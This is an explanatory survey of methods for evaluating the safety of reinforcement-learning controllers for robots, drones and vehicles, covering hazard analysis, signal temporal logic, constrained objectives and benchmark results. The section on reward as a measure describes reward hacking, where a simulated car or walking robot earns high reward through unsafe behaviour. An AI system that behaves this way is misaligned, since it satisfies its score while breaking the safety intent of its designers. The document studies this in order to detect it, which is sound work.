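# Evaluating the safety and trustworthiness of reinforcement-learning controllers in cyber-physical systems

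## What a reinforcement-learning controller is and why its safety is hard to judge

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error: it tries an action, receives a numerical score for the result, and over many repetitions shifts towards actions that score well. Engineers use it to produce controllers for cyber-physical systems, which combine a physical process with the computers, sensors and actuators that control it. Control engineers call the physical process the plant, whether it is a car, a robot arm or a chemical reactor. Evaluating a reinforcement-learning controller means finding out how, and how often, it brings the plant into a dangerous state, and under which conditions those findings hold.

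*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) names drone racing and walking by four-legged robots among the applications. *FetchMan* (2026) presents a humanoid robot that walks to an object and grasps it, guided by cameras on its head and wrists. In *Proprioception-Anchored Cross-Modal Pretraining for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Contact-Rich Assembly* (2026), a robot fits parts together using camera images and measured contact forces. Outside robotics, *To Learn or Not to Learn* (Schulte, Eichelbeck and Althoff, 2026) lists studies on building energy systems and greenhouse climate.

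### The closed loop: a delivery vehicle

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) describes a small example in which a two-wheeled vehicle has to carry goods to a destination. The area contains eight unsafe zones, which may damage the goods if the vehicle lingers in them, and one obstacle, which ends the mission if the vehicle hits it. All positions are random. The vehicle starts with 250 units of energy and loses one per time step even when standing still, so waiting is not a safe strategy.

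At every time step, the controller receives 48 range readings from the sensors: 16 for the destination, 16 for the unsafe zones and 16 for the obstacle. The readings in each set are spaced 22.5 degrees apart. From these, the controller computes a speed command for each of the vehicle's two wheels. The vehicle moves, which changes the readings the controller receives at the next step. The controller and plant together form a closed loop. One run of the loop, from a starting position to arrival, collision or an empty battery, is an episode, and the record of its states and actions is a trajectory.

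### The Markov decision process and the policy

The standard mathematical description of such a task is the Markov decision process. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, write it with six parts:

- *S*, the set of states. A state contains everything that bears on what happens next, here the positions of all objects, the vehicle's heading and its remaining energy.
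- *A*, the set of actions, here pairs of wheel speeds.
- *P*(s′ | s, a), the transition function: the probability of arriving in state s′ after action a in state s. It stands for the physics of the plant, chance included.
- *R*(s, a), the reward for taking action a in state s.
- ρ₀, the probability distribution of starting states.
- γ, the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards.

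"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Training searches for the behaviour with the highest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t. With γ = 0.99, a reward or a penalty for harm a hundred steps away counts for 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, of what it would count now.

Imrie and colleagues reward the delivery vehicle for every step that brings it nearer to its destination, and penalise it 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision. Ignoring discounting, a hundred steps in unsafe zones therefore reduce the total reward as much as one collision. No safety requirement sets this ratio, which is one reason a high reward is not in itself evidence of safety.

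Training produces a policy, usually written π, which is a function from what the controller observes to an action. In modern work the policy is nearly always a deep neural network, a long chain of weighted sums and simple non-linear functions whose weights training adjusts. The policy may observe only part of the state. For example, the vehicle's 48 readings contain nothing about remaining energy, so the policy cannot change the vehicle's route when the battery runs low.

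Control engineers write the same model, which they call the plant, as x₊ = f(x, u, w), where x is the present state, u the control input, w a disturbance and x₊ the next state. Schoellig and colleagues point out that the two descriptions are equivalent, since f and the random disturbance w together produce the probabilities in *P*. Likewise, "policy" and "feedback controller" mean the same thing.

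### Training in simulation, then freezing

The vehicle's designers chose an actor-critic method, which trains two networks side by side. The critic estimates how much reward will follow a given action in a given state. The actor is the policy, and training adjusts its weights to favour actions with higher estimates. The critic's estimates come from experience, including failures. Early in training, the vehicle drives into the obstacle because nothing has yet made that action unlikely. Imrie and colleagues planned 500 training episodes of up to 500 steps each, with the objects in new places every time. Schoellig and colleagues call methods of this type "extremely data hungry". Training on real hardware would be slow and would wreck vehicles, so engineers normally use a simulator. Errors in how the simulator models the plant can then carry over into the policy unnoticed.

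Developers usually freeze the policy before deployment, so its weights no longer change. *Dexterous Robot Manipulation from Human Demonstrations via Contact-Anchored Retargeting* (2026) reports frozen weights and no online adaptation for a policy running on robot hardware, and the assembly robot in *Proprioception-Anchored Cross-Modal Pretraining for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Contact-Rich Assembly* likewise ran without any update from real-world data. Some researchers instead let the policy keep adapting in use. This matters greatly to an evaluator, because test results on a frozen policy describe one fixed function, while a policy that keeps learning becomes a different function from the one that passed. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other machines with learned controllers, warns against presuming that evidence still holds after a material change.

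### Why a test set is not enough

Most machine-learning systems that evaluators assess are classifiers, such as a program that detects pedestrians in photographs. Each answer is right or wrong by itself, so the evaluator can collect labelled pictures, count the false alarms and misses, and compare the counts with an acceptable level.

A wheel command has no comparable label. A left turn towards an unsafe zone may be the best way around the obstacle or the start of a collision, and an evaluator can tell which only from the steps that follow. Imrie and colleagues conclude that evaluators should analyse sequences of steps rather than single state-action pairs.

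The risk of a mistake also grows with the number of steps. If a controller has a one-in-a-thousand chance of making a serious mistake at each step, independently of the other steps, the chance of at least one in 250 steps is 1 − 0.999²⁵⁰, or about 22 per cent. An accuracy of 99.9 per cent would therefore be poor for a controller that drives a car, even though it would be excellent for a classifier.

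The assumption of independence is too optimistic, because each action affects the next observation. A policy that drifts slightly towards the obstacle soon receives readings from close to it. If such readings were rare in training, the next command may be worse than the last, and the drift continues. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* describes the same pattern in long robot tasks, where an early error may become apparent only when recovery is difficult or impossible. A fixed set of recorded observations, such as a log of a careful human driver, therefore cannot replace closed-loop testing, because the policy under test will reach states that the driver did not.

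Xu and colleagues call the trust problems of reinforcement learning "orders of magnitude more complicated" than those of ordinary machine learning, because observations, plant dynamics, actions and rewards can each go wrong separately and also interact. This reasoning is sound, but they don't measure the difference, so "orders of magnitude" reads as emphasis.

### Why the usual proofs of control engineering are missing

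Conventional controllers also run in closed loops, and engineers have been able to certify them for decades, often because the control law is short enough to analyse. For example, suppose a vehicle's distance x from its intended line grows by a fifth at every step unless the controller acts: x₊ = 1.2x + u. With the control law u = −0.7x, the closed loop becomes x₊ = 0.5x, and the error halves at every step from any starting point. This calculation covers every trajectory, which no number of test drives could do. With many state variables, the numbers become matrices, x₊ = (A + BK)x, and the loop is stable if all eigenvalues of A + BK are smaller than 1 in magnitude. The proof is about the model, so it applies to the real system only to the extent that the model is accurate.

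A trained network's control law is spread over many weights, none of which means anything alone. Schoellig and colleagues compare families of learning-based control methods by the guarantees they give for the closed loop. Several can guarantee stability or constraint satisfaction under stated assumptions. For model-free reinforcement learning, which trains a policy without building a model of the plant, they list the guarantees as "none intrinsic". Networks are also harder to test than ordinary software. Software testers try to show that their tests have run every part of the code, but this measure is uninformative for a network because a single input runs every neuron.

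According to Schulte and colleagues, reinforcement learning is attractive where a suitable model of the plant is unavailable, but the lack of a model also makes it hard to prove that the controller is safe. They report one comparison for adaptive cruise control in which reinforcement learning outperformed a model-based controller when the model was badly wrong, and performed about the same when the modelling errors were small. When the errors are small, a designer who chooses reinforcement learning therefore gives up the easier safety argument for little benefit.

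Sometimes the evaluator cannot inspect the network. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) considers vendors who protect their intellectual property by delivering the policy as a sealed program or a remote service. The customer can only send observations and receive actions, so methods that need the weights are unavailable. Proof is still sometimes possible. Designers can use verification tools for neural networks or put a separately analysed safety mechanism around a policy, but both take work beyond training.

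### The operational design domain

No one can show that a controller is safe everywhere, so a safety claim must specify the conditions it covers. The car industry calls these conditions the operational design domain, a term from the standard SAE J3016. They are the conditions under which designers intend the system to function, including weather, geography, time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. Hawkins, in *Defining the operating environment*, gives two reasons for the limits. The sensors may fail to give an adequate picture, as when low sun blinds a camera, or the vehicle may be unable to act reliably, as when ice lengthens its stopping distance.

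Once developers have written the domain down, they must show that the vehicle operates safely inside it. Hawkins explains that they must also show that the vehicle detects when the conditions no longer hold and then reaches a safe state, for instance by returning control to a driver. A condition that nobody thought to list is dangerous because it may be missing from the tests too. Regulators now ask for the description. In June, UN News (2026) reported the adoption of the United Nations regulation on automated driving. A draft of the regulation, as summarised by the law firm Sidley, requires manufacturers to state geographic limits, road types and speed limits, weather and lighting, and the other road users their system can expect.

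The delivery vehicle's domain might consist of a flat floor, one stationary obstacle, eight unsafe zones of known size, a full battery at the start and all 48 sensor readings working. If a walking person replaced the stationary obstacle, the old test results would no longer support a claim about the vehicle's safety.

GS and colleagues define the domain more narrowly. They add increasing levels of noise to a policy's observations and actions, and define the domain as the levels at which the policy still meets its targets. This gives the domain a measured boundary, whereas most descriptions define it only in words. But the boundary covers only the disturbances that the testers inject, so a policy that tolerates 10 per cent sensor noise may still fail when it encounters a second obstacle.

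### Dimensions of trustworthiness

Xu and colleagues divide the trustworthiness of reinforcement learning into robustness, safety and generalisability. These overlap, but their formal definitions differ in ways that matter for testing.

Robustness is the ability to withstand perturbations and uncertainty, such as a noisy range sensor, a weak motor or an attacker who manipulates a camera image. Formally, a designer seeks the policy π that maximises the minimum of J(π, U) over U. Here J is the expected total reward, and U is an uncertain element, such as the observed state or the executed action, that may take any value in a stated set. An evaluator receives a fixed π and so only has to find the worst disturbance, which is the value of U in that set that minimises J.

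Safety concerns limits that the system must not breach. Xu and colleagues express it through a cost, a signal that counts or weighs breaches and is separate from the reward. One version of the requirement keeps the expected total cost of an episode below a threshold, and a stricter version keeps the cost below the threshold at every step. The first version suits time spent in unsafe zones, while the second suits collisions. However, a controller can meet a limit on the expected total and still fail badly on one mission. If nine missions spend no time in unsafe zones and a tenth spends 150 steps there, the average is 15 steps per mission, which satisfies a limit of 20 even though the tenth load of goods is ruined.

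Generalisability is how well a controller performs in environments other than those it was trained in, such as another city or season for a self-driving car. Xu and colleagues distinguish test environments drawn from the same distribution as the training environments, from a different one, and from one that changes over time. New combinations of familiar conditions count as different, such as a wet road at night for a policy trained only on wet roads by day and dry roads by night. A wrong friction value in the simulator could fall under robustness or generalisability. Roughly, the formulas for robustness measure the worst case in a bounded set, while those for generalisability measure the average over a new population of environments.

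In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues (2025) adopt these dimensions in SAFE-RL, a question-based framework for building safety arguments, and add transparency. A transparent system is clear, interpretable and auditable, so that people can oversee it and reconstruct what happened after a failure. They concede that transparency is interwoven with safety, but list it separately to stress the human side. Transparency is also a different sort of property because trajectories can show whether a vehicle hits things but not whether its operator could have understood why.

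*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* treats trustworthiness as a property of the whole deployed system, not just the policy. Sensor drift, a late message or a worn actuator can turn an acceptable command into a dangerous movement. The delivery vehicle's policy may respond correctly to the readings it receives and still steer into an obstacle because one of the 16 obstacle sensors has slipped out of alignment.

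## From hazards to requirements that can be tested

The designers of the delivery vehicle decided for themselves that it must not hit the obstacle or linger in unsafe zones. For a car or a chemical reactor, the list of dangers is longer and less obvious, and a danger left off the list will probably be left out of the tests too. Safety engineers therefore use systematic hazard analysis to draw up the list. They must then turn each entry into a requirement precise enough to check against a recorded trajectory.

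### Hazard and operability studies

A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, is a structured search for ways a system could depart from its design. IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), the international guide to the method, describes how a team of specialists divides the system into parts and writes down what each part should do. The team then applies guide words such as NO, MORE, LESS, REVERSE, EARLY and LATE to each property of each part. For the speed command to the delivery vehicle's left wheel, MORE could mean that the wheel turns too fast, and LATE could mean that the command arrives after the vehicle should have turned. The team looks for the causes and consequences of every deviation it finds credible.

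The result of a HAZOP study depends heavily on who takes part. *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (2016) also warns of a combinatorial explosion when the team considers too many deviations. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) points out that HAZOP assumes trouble arises only through deviations from the intended design. This is a further problem for learned controllers, because the designer of a policy specifies a reward, not an intended wheel command for each situation. If the reward makes a shortcut through an unsafe zone worthwhile, a vehicle that takes it has not deviated from anything the designers specified.

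### System-theoretic process analysis

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) does not make this assumption. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) treats safety as a control problem, so an accident can happen even when every part works as specified. The method has four steps.

The analysts ask everyone with a stake in the system which losses they could not accept, such as deaths, damage or a failed mission. They then identify the hazards, which are states of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst-case surroundings. For a nuclear power station, the release of radioactive material is a hazard because the designers can control it, unlike the wind or the position of the nearest town. Brake failure is a possible cause of a hazard, such as a vehicle coming too close to something, rather than a hazard itself. Leveson and Thomas recommend listing no more than about seven to ten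 hazards and advise against describing them as "unsafe", since that makes the definition circular. Each hazard can be reworded as a constraint on the system, so "aircraft violate minimum separation" becomes "aircraft must satisfy minimum separation".

Next the analysts draw the system's control structure as a set of feedback loops. Each controller, whether a person or a computer, sends control actions to a process and receives feedback from it. A controller has a control algorithm, which is its rule for choosing actions, and a process model, which is its internal picture of the process. Many accidents begin when the process model is wrong, for example when a pilot thinks a climbing aircraft is descending.

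**Unsafe control actions.** For each control action, the analysts look for situations in which it would lead to a hazard. There are four ways this can happen:

- The controller does not provide the action when the situation calls for it.
- The controller provides it when it should not, or in the wrong amount or direction.
- The action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The action stops too soon or goes on too long.

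Leveson and Thomas call these categories provably complete. The claim covers the types of unsafe action, but analysts still have to identify the situations in which they occur. The same command can be right in one situation and wrong in another, so an airliner's automatic brake should act on landing but must not act during a normal take-off. Negating each unsafe control action gives a constraint on the controller. For example, late braking becomes a rule that the brake must act within "TBD seconds" of touchdown. Nobody can test this rule until an engineer replaces "TBD" (to be determined) with a number.

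**Loss scenarios.** Finally, the analysts work backwards from each unsafe control action to its possible causes. Suppose the automatic brake does nothing after landing. The anti-skid system may have briefly made the wheel-speed reading drop to zero, so the controller's process model wrongly shows a stationary aircraft. Or the wheels may be sliding on a wet runway, so the touchdown signal does not arrive. No component has to break in either case. The analysts also consider correct commands that the plant fails to carry out. They use the scenarios to derive further requirements and test cases, such as landings on a wet runway.

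### Why a learned policy needs a different treatment

*RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) argues that the control-structure step fails when a policy is learned end to end, with a single network turning sensor readings into control commands. A conventional drone has separate modules for perception, path planning and motor control, and an analyst can examine each one against its stated task. A drone with an end-to-end policy has no such modules, no written control algorithm and no identifiable process model. Examining every combination of state and action instead is intractable because both vary continuously.

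Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, had less trouble when they applied ordinary STPA to three AI systems, including a reinforcement-learning controller that sets insulin doses for people with diabetes. They drew the learning agent and the insulin pump as controllers, and found that the search for unsafe control actions needed only minimal modification.

An analyst can always draw the policy as one box in the control structure and ask which doses would harm the patient, so it is too strong to say that the diagram itself "breaks down". It is harder to explain why the policy would choose such a dose, since that explanation normally comes from the control algorithm and the process model. In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) try to look inside the policy by adding the network's layers, data collection and training to the control structure.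 Senczyszyn and colleagues keep the policy as a single box and rely on experiments.

RL-STPA starts with losses and hazards, as standard STPA does. Analysts then divide the mission into phases, such as take-off and landing, instead of modelling the control structure. They can also group states in which the network shows similar internal activity, or ask experts where the natural divisions are. Training still covers the whole mission, but evaluators test each phase separately.

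For each phase, the evaluators list unsafe control actions and run the policy under a grid of disturbances. The grid includes sensor noise, sensor delays of up to five frames, the loss of up to half the field of view, slow actuators, fog, moving obstacles and wind of up to 40 miles per hour (18 m/s). The evaluators look for correlations between disturbances and failures, and use them to derive limits on where the policy may operate and changes to the reward or the training programme. After retraining, they repeat the analysis, starting from the division into phases, until the policy meets the safety criteria.

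### The drone case

Senczyszyn and colleagues demonstrate RL-STPA on a simulated four-rotor drone that delivers a package in a forest. The drone must stay at least 0.25 m from obstacles, fly no faster than 15 m/s and deliver within 0.5 m of the target. The losses are injury or death, property damage, damage to the drone and mission failure. The three hazards are coming too close to an obstacle, failing to reach the destination and failing to recover from an excessive manoeuvre.

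They trained the policy for 20 million time steps and divided the mission into take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing. The published results cover only obstacle avoidance, so they do not show whether the drone meets the 0.5 m delivery limit. In this phase, the unsafe control actions are failing to avoid an obstacle, avoiding one that is not there, reacting too late, and reacting with too little force. "Obstacle avoidance" is a label that evaluators give to a stretch of flight, not a command that the policy issues, and a weak swerve and a late one can produce very similar paths.

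Each test started the drone at a fixed distance from an obstacle, with the target on the far side. With one tree in the way, the success rate fell as the wind rose:

| Wind speed | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

The rate was 90 per cent over 20 runs with a cluster of three trees and no wind. Senczyszyn and colleagues attribute these failures to avoidance manoeuvres that were too weak. In the 9 m/s wind, some manoeuvres were too weak and others too strong.

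The table does not include the most important finding. Even with one tree and no wind, the drone breached the main safety requirement by coming closer than 0.25 m to the tree, although all 20 runs counted as successes.

Senczyszyn and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the policy is safe to deploy where conditions closely match its training, with obstacles of constant size and wind of up to 4.5 m/s. Their data do not support this, because the policy failed its separation requirement in the easiest condition they tested and first failed to get past the tree at that same wind speed of 4.5 m/s. The results support only the weaker claim that the simulated drone usually gets past a single tree in light wind.

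As countermeasures, they added 3 million training steps at each wind level and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles. They do not report how the retrained policy performed, so using the findings to improve training is still untested. They also do not compare RL-STPA with an ordinary robustness test, which might well have varied the wind too. They concede that the division into phases relies on expert judgement, that correlations do not explain why the network fails, and that the method is not guaranteed to find every loss scenario. Thorough perturbation testing also takes substantial resources, and all the results assume an accurate simulator.

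### Signal temporal logic

The drone's requirements are fairly precise, but they still have gaps. "Within 0.5 m of the target" has no deadline, so a drone that circles for an hour before landing would pass. Writing requirements in a formal language exposes such omissions and lets a program check thousands of trajectories in the same way. Signal temporal logic, which expresses requirements on how measured quantities change over time, is a common choice for cyber-physical systems. *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* (Song, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) uses it to test learned controllers for industrial systems, including adaptive cruise control and a steam condenser.

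Donzé, Ferrère and Maler (2013), in *Efficient Robust Monitoring for STL*, give the syntax in one line:

φ ::= true | x ≥ 0 | ¬φ | φ ∧ ψ | φ U[a,b] ψ

A formula φ is either "true", a comparison with zero involving a measured signal x, or a combination of smaller formulas through "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "until" (U). Other thresholds can be rewritten as comparisons with zero. For example, "distance d is at least 5" becomes d − 5 ≥ 0. The formula φ U[a,b] ψ means that ψ becomes true at some moment between a and b seconds from now, and that φ holds until then. "Or" (∨), "eventually" (F) and "always" (G) are abbreviations. F[a,b] φ stands for true U[a,b] φ, and G[a,b] φ stands for ¬F[a,b] ¬φ, which means that φ never fails during the interval.

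A yes-or-no answer would treat a miss by a centimetre and a miss by ten metres alike. The robustness degree, written ρ, is a number that gives the margin by which a trajectory satisfies or breaks a formula. A program computes it from the inside of the formula outwards:

| Formula | Robustness degree at time t |
|---|---|
| x ≥ 0 | x(t) |
| ¬φ | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ ∧ ψ | the smaller of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
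| φ ∨ ψ | the larger of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| G[a,b] φ | the minimum of ρ(φ, t′) for t′ from t + a to t + b |
| F[a,b] φ | the maximum of ρ(φ, t′) for t′ from t + a to t + b |
| φ U[a,b] ψ | the maximum, for t′ from t + a to t + b, of the smaller of ρ(ψ, t′) and the minimum of ρ(φ, t″) for t″ from t to t′ |

"Always" takes a minimum because one bad moment is enough to break it, while "eventually" takes a maximum because one good moment is enough.

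The requirement that a vehicle's distance d from the nearest object is always at least 5 m can be written as G(d − 5 ≥ 0). Suppose the distance, measured once a second, is 12, 8, 5.5 and 7 m. The margins are 7, 3, 0.5 and 2, and the robustness degree is the smallest of these, 0.5. If the third reading were 4.8 m instead, its margin would be −0.2, and so would the robustness degree.

Donzé and colleagues prove that a trajectory satisfies the formula if the degree is positive and violates it if the degree is negative. A degree of exactly zero is compatible with either. They also prove that if the degree is positive, any other trajectory that differs from the recorded one by less than the degree at every moment satisfies the formula too. In the example with a degree of 0.5, a range sensor with an error below 0.5 m therefore could not have hidden a violation at the measured moments. Donzé and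 colleagues join the measurements with straight lines, but a real vehicle may have come closer in between.

Requirements about reactions need a time limit. Suppose that whenever the distance is below 10 m, the vehicle must slow to 2 m/s or less within two seconds. "If A then B" means the same as "not A, or B", so the formula, with v for speed, is

G( d − 10 ≥ 0 ∨ F[0,2] (2 − v ≥ 0) )

and its degree is the minimum over t of the larger of d(t) − 10 and the best value of 2 − v in the following two seconds. Let the distances again be 12, 8, 5.5 and 7 m, and let the speeds, recorded for two seconds longer, be 5, 3, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.5 m/s. At the start the distance is above 10 m, which gives a value of 2. At each of the next three seconds the vehicle reaches 1.5 m/s in time, which gives 0.5. The degree is 0.5. If the vehicle instead stays at 3 m/s until the third second and reaches 1.5 m/s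 at the fourth, the value at the first second is −1, and so is the degree. The vehicle did slow down, but too late.

Joining several requirements in one formula can cause trouble when their margins have different units. For example, a drone's limits on separation, in metres, and speed, in metres per second, combine into G(d − 0.25 ≥ 0) ∧ G(15 − v ≥ 0). The degree to which the drone satisfies this formula is its smallest margin, so if it passes a tree with 0.3 m to spare, the degree cannot exceed 0.3. Raising its top speed from 5 to 14 m/s would then leave the degree unchanged, because the speed margin would still be 1. Chen, Vargas de Mendonça and colleagues mention this "scale problem" in *A General Framework for Robust Quantitative Semantics of Signal Temporal Logic* in connection with falsification, the automated search for a scenario that breaks a requirement. Dividing each margin by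 a typical value helps, but choosing that value requires judgement.

Chen and colleagues also compare other ways to compute the degree. Some replace the minimum with a smooth approximation, which makes automated searches easier. However, Chen and colleagues show that one such version can give a positive score to a trajectory that breaks the requirement. An evaluator should check whether a tool has this flaw before relying on its scores.

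Averaging the degree over many episodes can hide violations, just as averaging the cost can. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, warn that a policy can achieve a high expected degree through a few excellent trajectories while often violating the requirement.

### Requirements that resist formalisation

Standard signal temporal logic cannot express some precise requirements, such as a limit on the total time a delivery vehicle spends in unsafe zones. The harm to its goods depends on this total, even if the vehicle keeps leaving and re-entering the zones. *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) adds an operator that counts the time steps at which a condition holds and compares the count with a threshold.

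Other requirements are too vague to write in any formal language. Under the drone's second constraint, if the drone comes too close to an obstacle, the violation "must be detected and measures taken to prevent collision". An engineer would have to decide what counts as a measure and how soon it must follow. For the insulin controller, Rismani and colleagues include loss of comfort and autonomy among the losses. Blood sugar can be measured, but no formula over it captures whether patients feel in control of their treatment. Evaluators can measure a substitute, such as the number of alarms per night, but they then need to argue separately that it is adequate.

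A formula can also be clear and still be wrong. A vehicle that never moves satisfies "always stay 5 m from everything" as long as nothing approaches it, so evaluators must also check that the controller does its job. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), which studies how people understand a related logic, points out that a checking tool has no safeguard against a misunderstood property and will apply it as written.

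Such misunderstandings are common. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people whether sets of rules in signal temporal logic would guarantee that a team won a simple game of capture the flag. On average, participants judged 45 per cent of the cases correctly. Half of the rule sets did guarantee a win, so answering "yes" every time would have scored about 50 per cent. When the rules allowed the team to lose, participants were wrong more often than right. Missing such a flaw is the more dangerous mistake for a safety reviewer. Translating the formulas into English or drawing them as decision trees made no significant difference.

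People who knew formal methods did better but were especially prone to overconfidence. Only 13 of the 62 rated themselves as familiar with the field, so the study is weaker evidence about specialists. The study is still a good reason to test a formula on good and bad example trajectories before using it to judge a controller. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), the user only labels example runs as acceptable or not, and a program discards every candidate formula that is inconsistent with a label.

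### Hazards nobody listed

None of these techniques helps with a danger that nobody has thought of, though STPA offers a partial check. If analysts find an alarming control action that leads to none of the listed hazards, Leveson and Thomas advise them to look for a missing hazard. Rismani and colleagues add that retraining or a new use may change what the system does after the analysis is complete, a danger that analysts of conventional systems rarely have to consider. An evaluator should therefore review the hazard list, as well as rerun the old tests, whenever the policy changes.

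Experiments can reveal surprises, but mainly along the dimensions that the testers vary. Senczyszyn and colleagues found the drone's weakness in wind because they included wind in their test grid. If its lidar tended to miss thin branches, varying the simulated wind would not have revealed the problem, and neither would testing in a forest made only of tree trunks.

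## Measuring safety and performance

Once the requirements are written down, an evaluator can run the controller many times and record the trajectories. Thousands of trajectories are too many to read, so the evaluator has to reduce them to a few summary measures. The choice of measures matters because two reasonable ones can rank the same controllers in opposite orders.

### Why reward is not a measure of safety

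Developers usually choose between policies by comparing the total reward each earns per episode. But a policy can earn a high reward through behaviour its designers did not want, which researchers call reward hacking. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of test tasks, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for every trip and pays a fine for every collision. Suppose a trip earns 20 and the fine is 100. A careful car completes two trips an hour without a collision and earns 40. A reckless car completes five trips an hour but has a collision every two hours, so it earns 100 − 50 = 50 an hour, and training would favour it.

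*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports results for a simulated walking robot called Ant. The reward increased with the robot's speed, while a separate cost recorded speeding. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common training algorithm that ignores the cost, produced the policy with the highest reward, but that policy's cost was 38 times the limit. Eight algorithms that took the cost into account produced policies that all stayed within the limit and earned between 38 and 55 per cent of PPO's reward. Ranking the nine policies by reward would therefore have put the only unsafe one first. This is a mild case of reward hacking, since the reward left out the speed limit and the robot exploited no bug.

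One way to discourage breaches is to subtract a penalty from the reward for each one, as the designers of the delivery vehicle did. Ray, Achiam and Amodei argue in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a designer cannot know in advance which penalty will produce the required level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the policy learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the policy may learn nothing.

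### The constrained Markov decision process

Ray and colleagues propose to keep safety out of the reward altogether. A constrained Markov decision process is a Markov decision process with an added cost function c and a limit d. The task is to find the policy π that

maximises E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T] subject to E[c₀ + c₁ + … + c_T] ≤ d

where rₜ and cₜ are the reward and the cost at step t, T is the last step, and E is the average over all the episodes that π could produce. A system with several safety limits can have several costs, each with its own d. The designer now chooses an acceptable outcome instead of a penalty. In OpenAI's example, the designer sets an acceptable collision rate, and the training algorithm raises the fine until the car meets it.

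An evaluator can check a finished policy without solving this problem, by running the policy, averaging the total cost per episode and comparing the result with d. The costs should be undiscounted. Ji and colleagues discount them in their formal definition, which is convenient for the mathematics of training, but in an evaluation discounting would make a collision late in an episode count for almost nothing.

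Critics argue that constraints only move the specification problem from the reward to the cost function, which a designer can get wrong just as easily. Ray and colleagues accept that costs can be wrong, but expect them to be easier to reuse. A rule against striking people applies whatever a robot is building, whereas a reward for assembling one product is of little use for assembling another. They do not test this conjecture. A more certain benefit of separating costs from rewards is that evaluators can see the safety result separately from the task result.

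### Averages, violation rates and tail risk

The limit d applies to the average cost, which can hide a disaster such as the delivery vehicle's one ruined load. Suppose controller A has a cost of 0 in 99 episodes and 1,000 in one. Its average cost is 10, so it satisfies a limit of 25. Controller B has the same average, but its cost is 10 in every episode. Controller C has a cost of 0 in 99 episodes and 30 in one.

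| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 10 | 10 | 0.3 |
| Episodes with a cost above 25 | 1% | 0% | 1% |
| Worst episode | 1,000 | 10 | 30 |
| Conditional value at risk, worst 5% | 200 | 10 | 6 |
| Conditional value at risk, worst 1% | 1,000 | 10 | 30 |

The per-episode violation rate is the share of episodes that breach the limit. It distinguishes A from B but is the same for A and C, even though A's failure has more than thirty times the cost of C's. The rate also depends on what counts as a violation. If any cost above zero counts, the rate is 1 per cent for A and 100 per cent for B, which reverses their ranking.

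The worst case shows the severity of A's failure, but it can only stay the same or get worse as testing continues, so a controller that has run for 10,000 episodes will tend to look worse than an equally good one that has run for 100. Comparisons of worst cases therefore need equal numbers of episodes.

Conditional value at risk is the average cost over a chosen fraction of the worst episodes. For A, the worst 5 per cent are five episodes, with costs of 1,000, 0, 0, 0 and 0, so the result is 1,000/5 = 200. This measure reflects both how often failures happen and how bad they are. Plain value at risk is a different measure, the cost that a chosen share of episodes does not exceed. At 99 per cent, A's value at risk is 0, because 99 of its 100 episodes have a cost of 0.

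Chemingui, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SteinGate*, call the reliance on averages "expectation myopia". They also warn that estimates of rare events are unstable. In the example, A's conditional value at risk would fall from 200 to 0 without its one bad episode. Their method divides each episode's cost by the limit and caps the result at 1. This makes the estimates steadier, but with a limit of 25 it gives A's bad episode and C's small excess the same value. That is reasonable when every breach is equally unacceptable, but a poor choice when harm grows with the size of the breach.

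### Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium

Researchers mostly compare algorithms on shared sets of simulated tasks. Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in November 2019, was an early and influential one. A robot has to reach a series of goals, press buttons or push a box across a cluttered floor. The robot can be a simple steerable point, a two-wheeled car or a four-legged robot called Doggo. Combining the three robots, three tasks and two levels of clutter gives 18 environments with safety constraints. The layout changes at random before every episode, so a policy cannot succeed by memorising a route.

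The cost is 1 at every step in which the robot does something unsafe, and 0 otherwise. Depending on the task, unsafe behaviour includes entering a marked hazard zone, touching a pillar or a moving object, moving a fragile vase, and pressing the wrong button. Ray and colleagues ran episodes of 1,000 steps with a cost limit of 25, so a policy passed if it was unsafe in at most 2.5 per cent of steps on average.

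Over the 18 tasks, a version of PPO that adjusts its penalty to meet the cost limit removed about 97 per cent of ordinary PPO's excess cost but earned only 24 per cent as much reward. Its reward on the Doggo tasks was zero, so its low costs there don't show that it learned to walk safely. Constrained policy optimisation, another algorithm, should in theory nearly satisfy the limit after every update, but it failed to do so on virtually all the tasks. Ray and colleagues attribute this to approximation errors.

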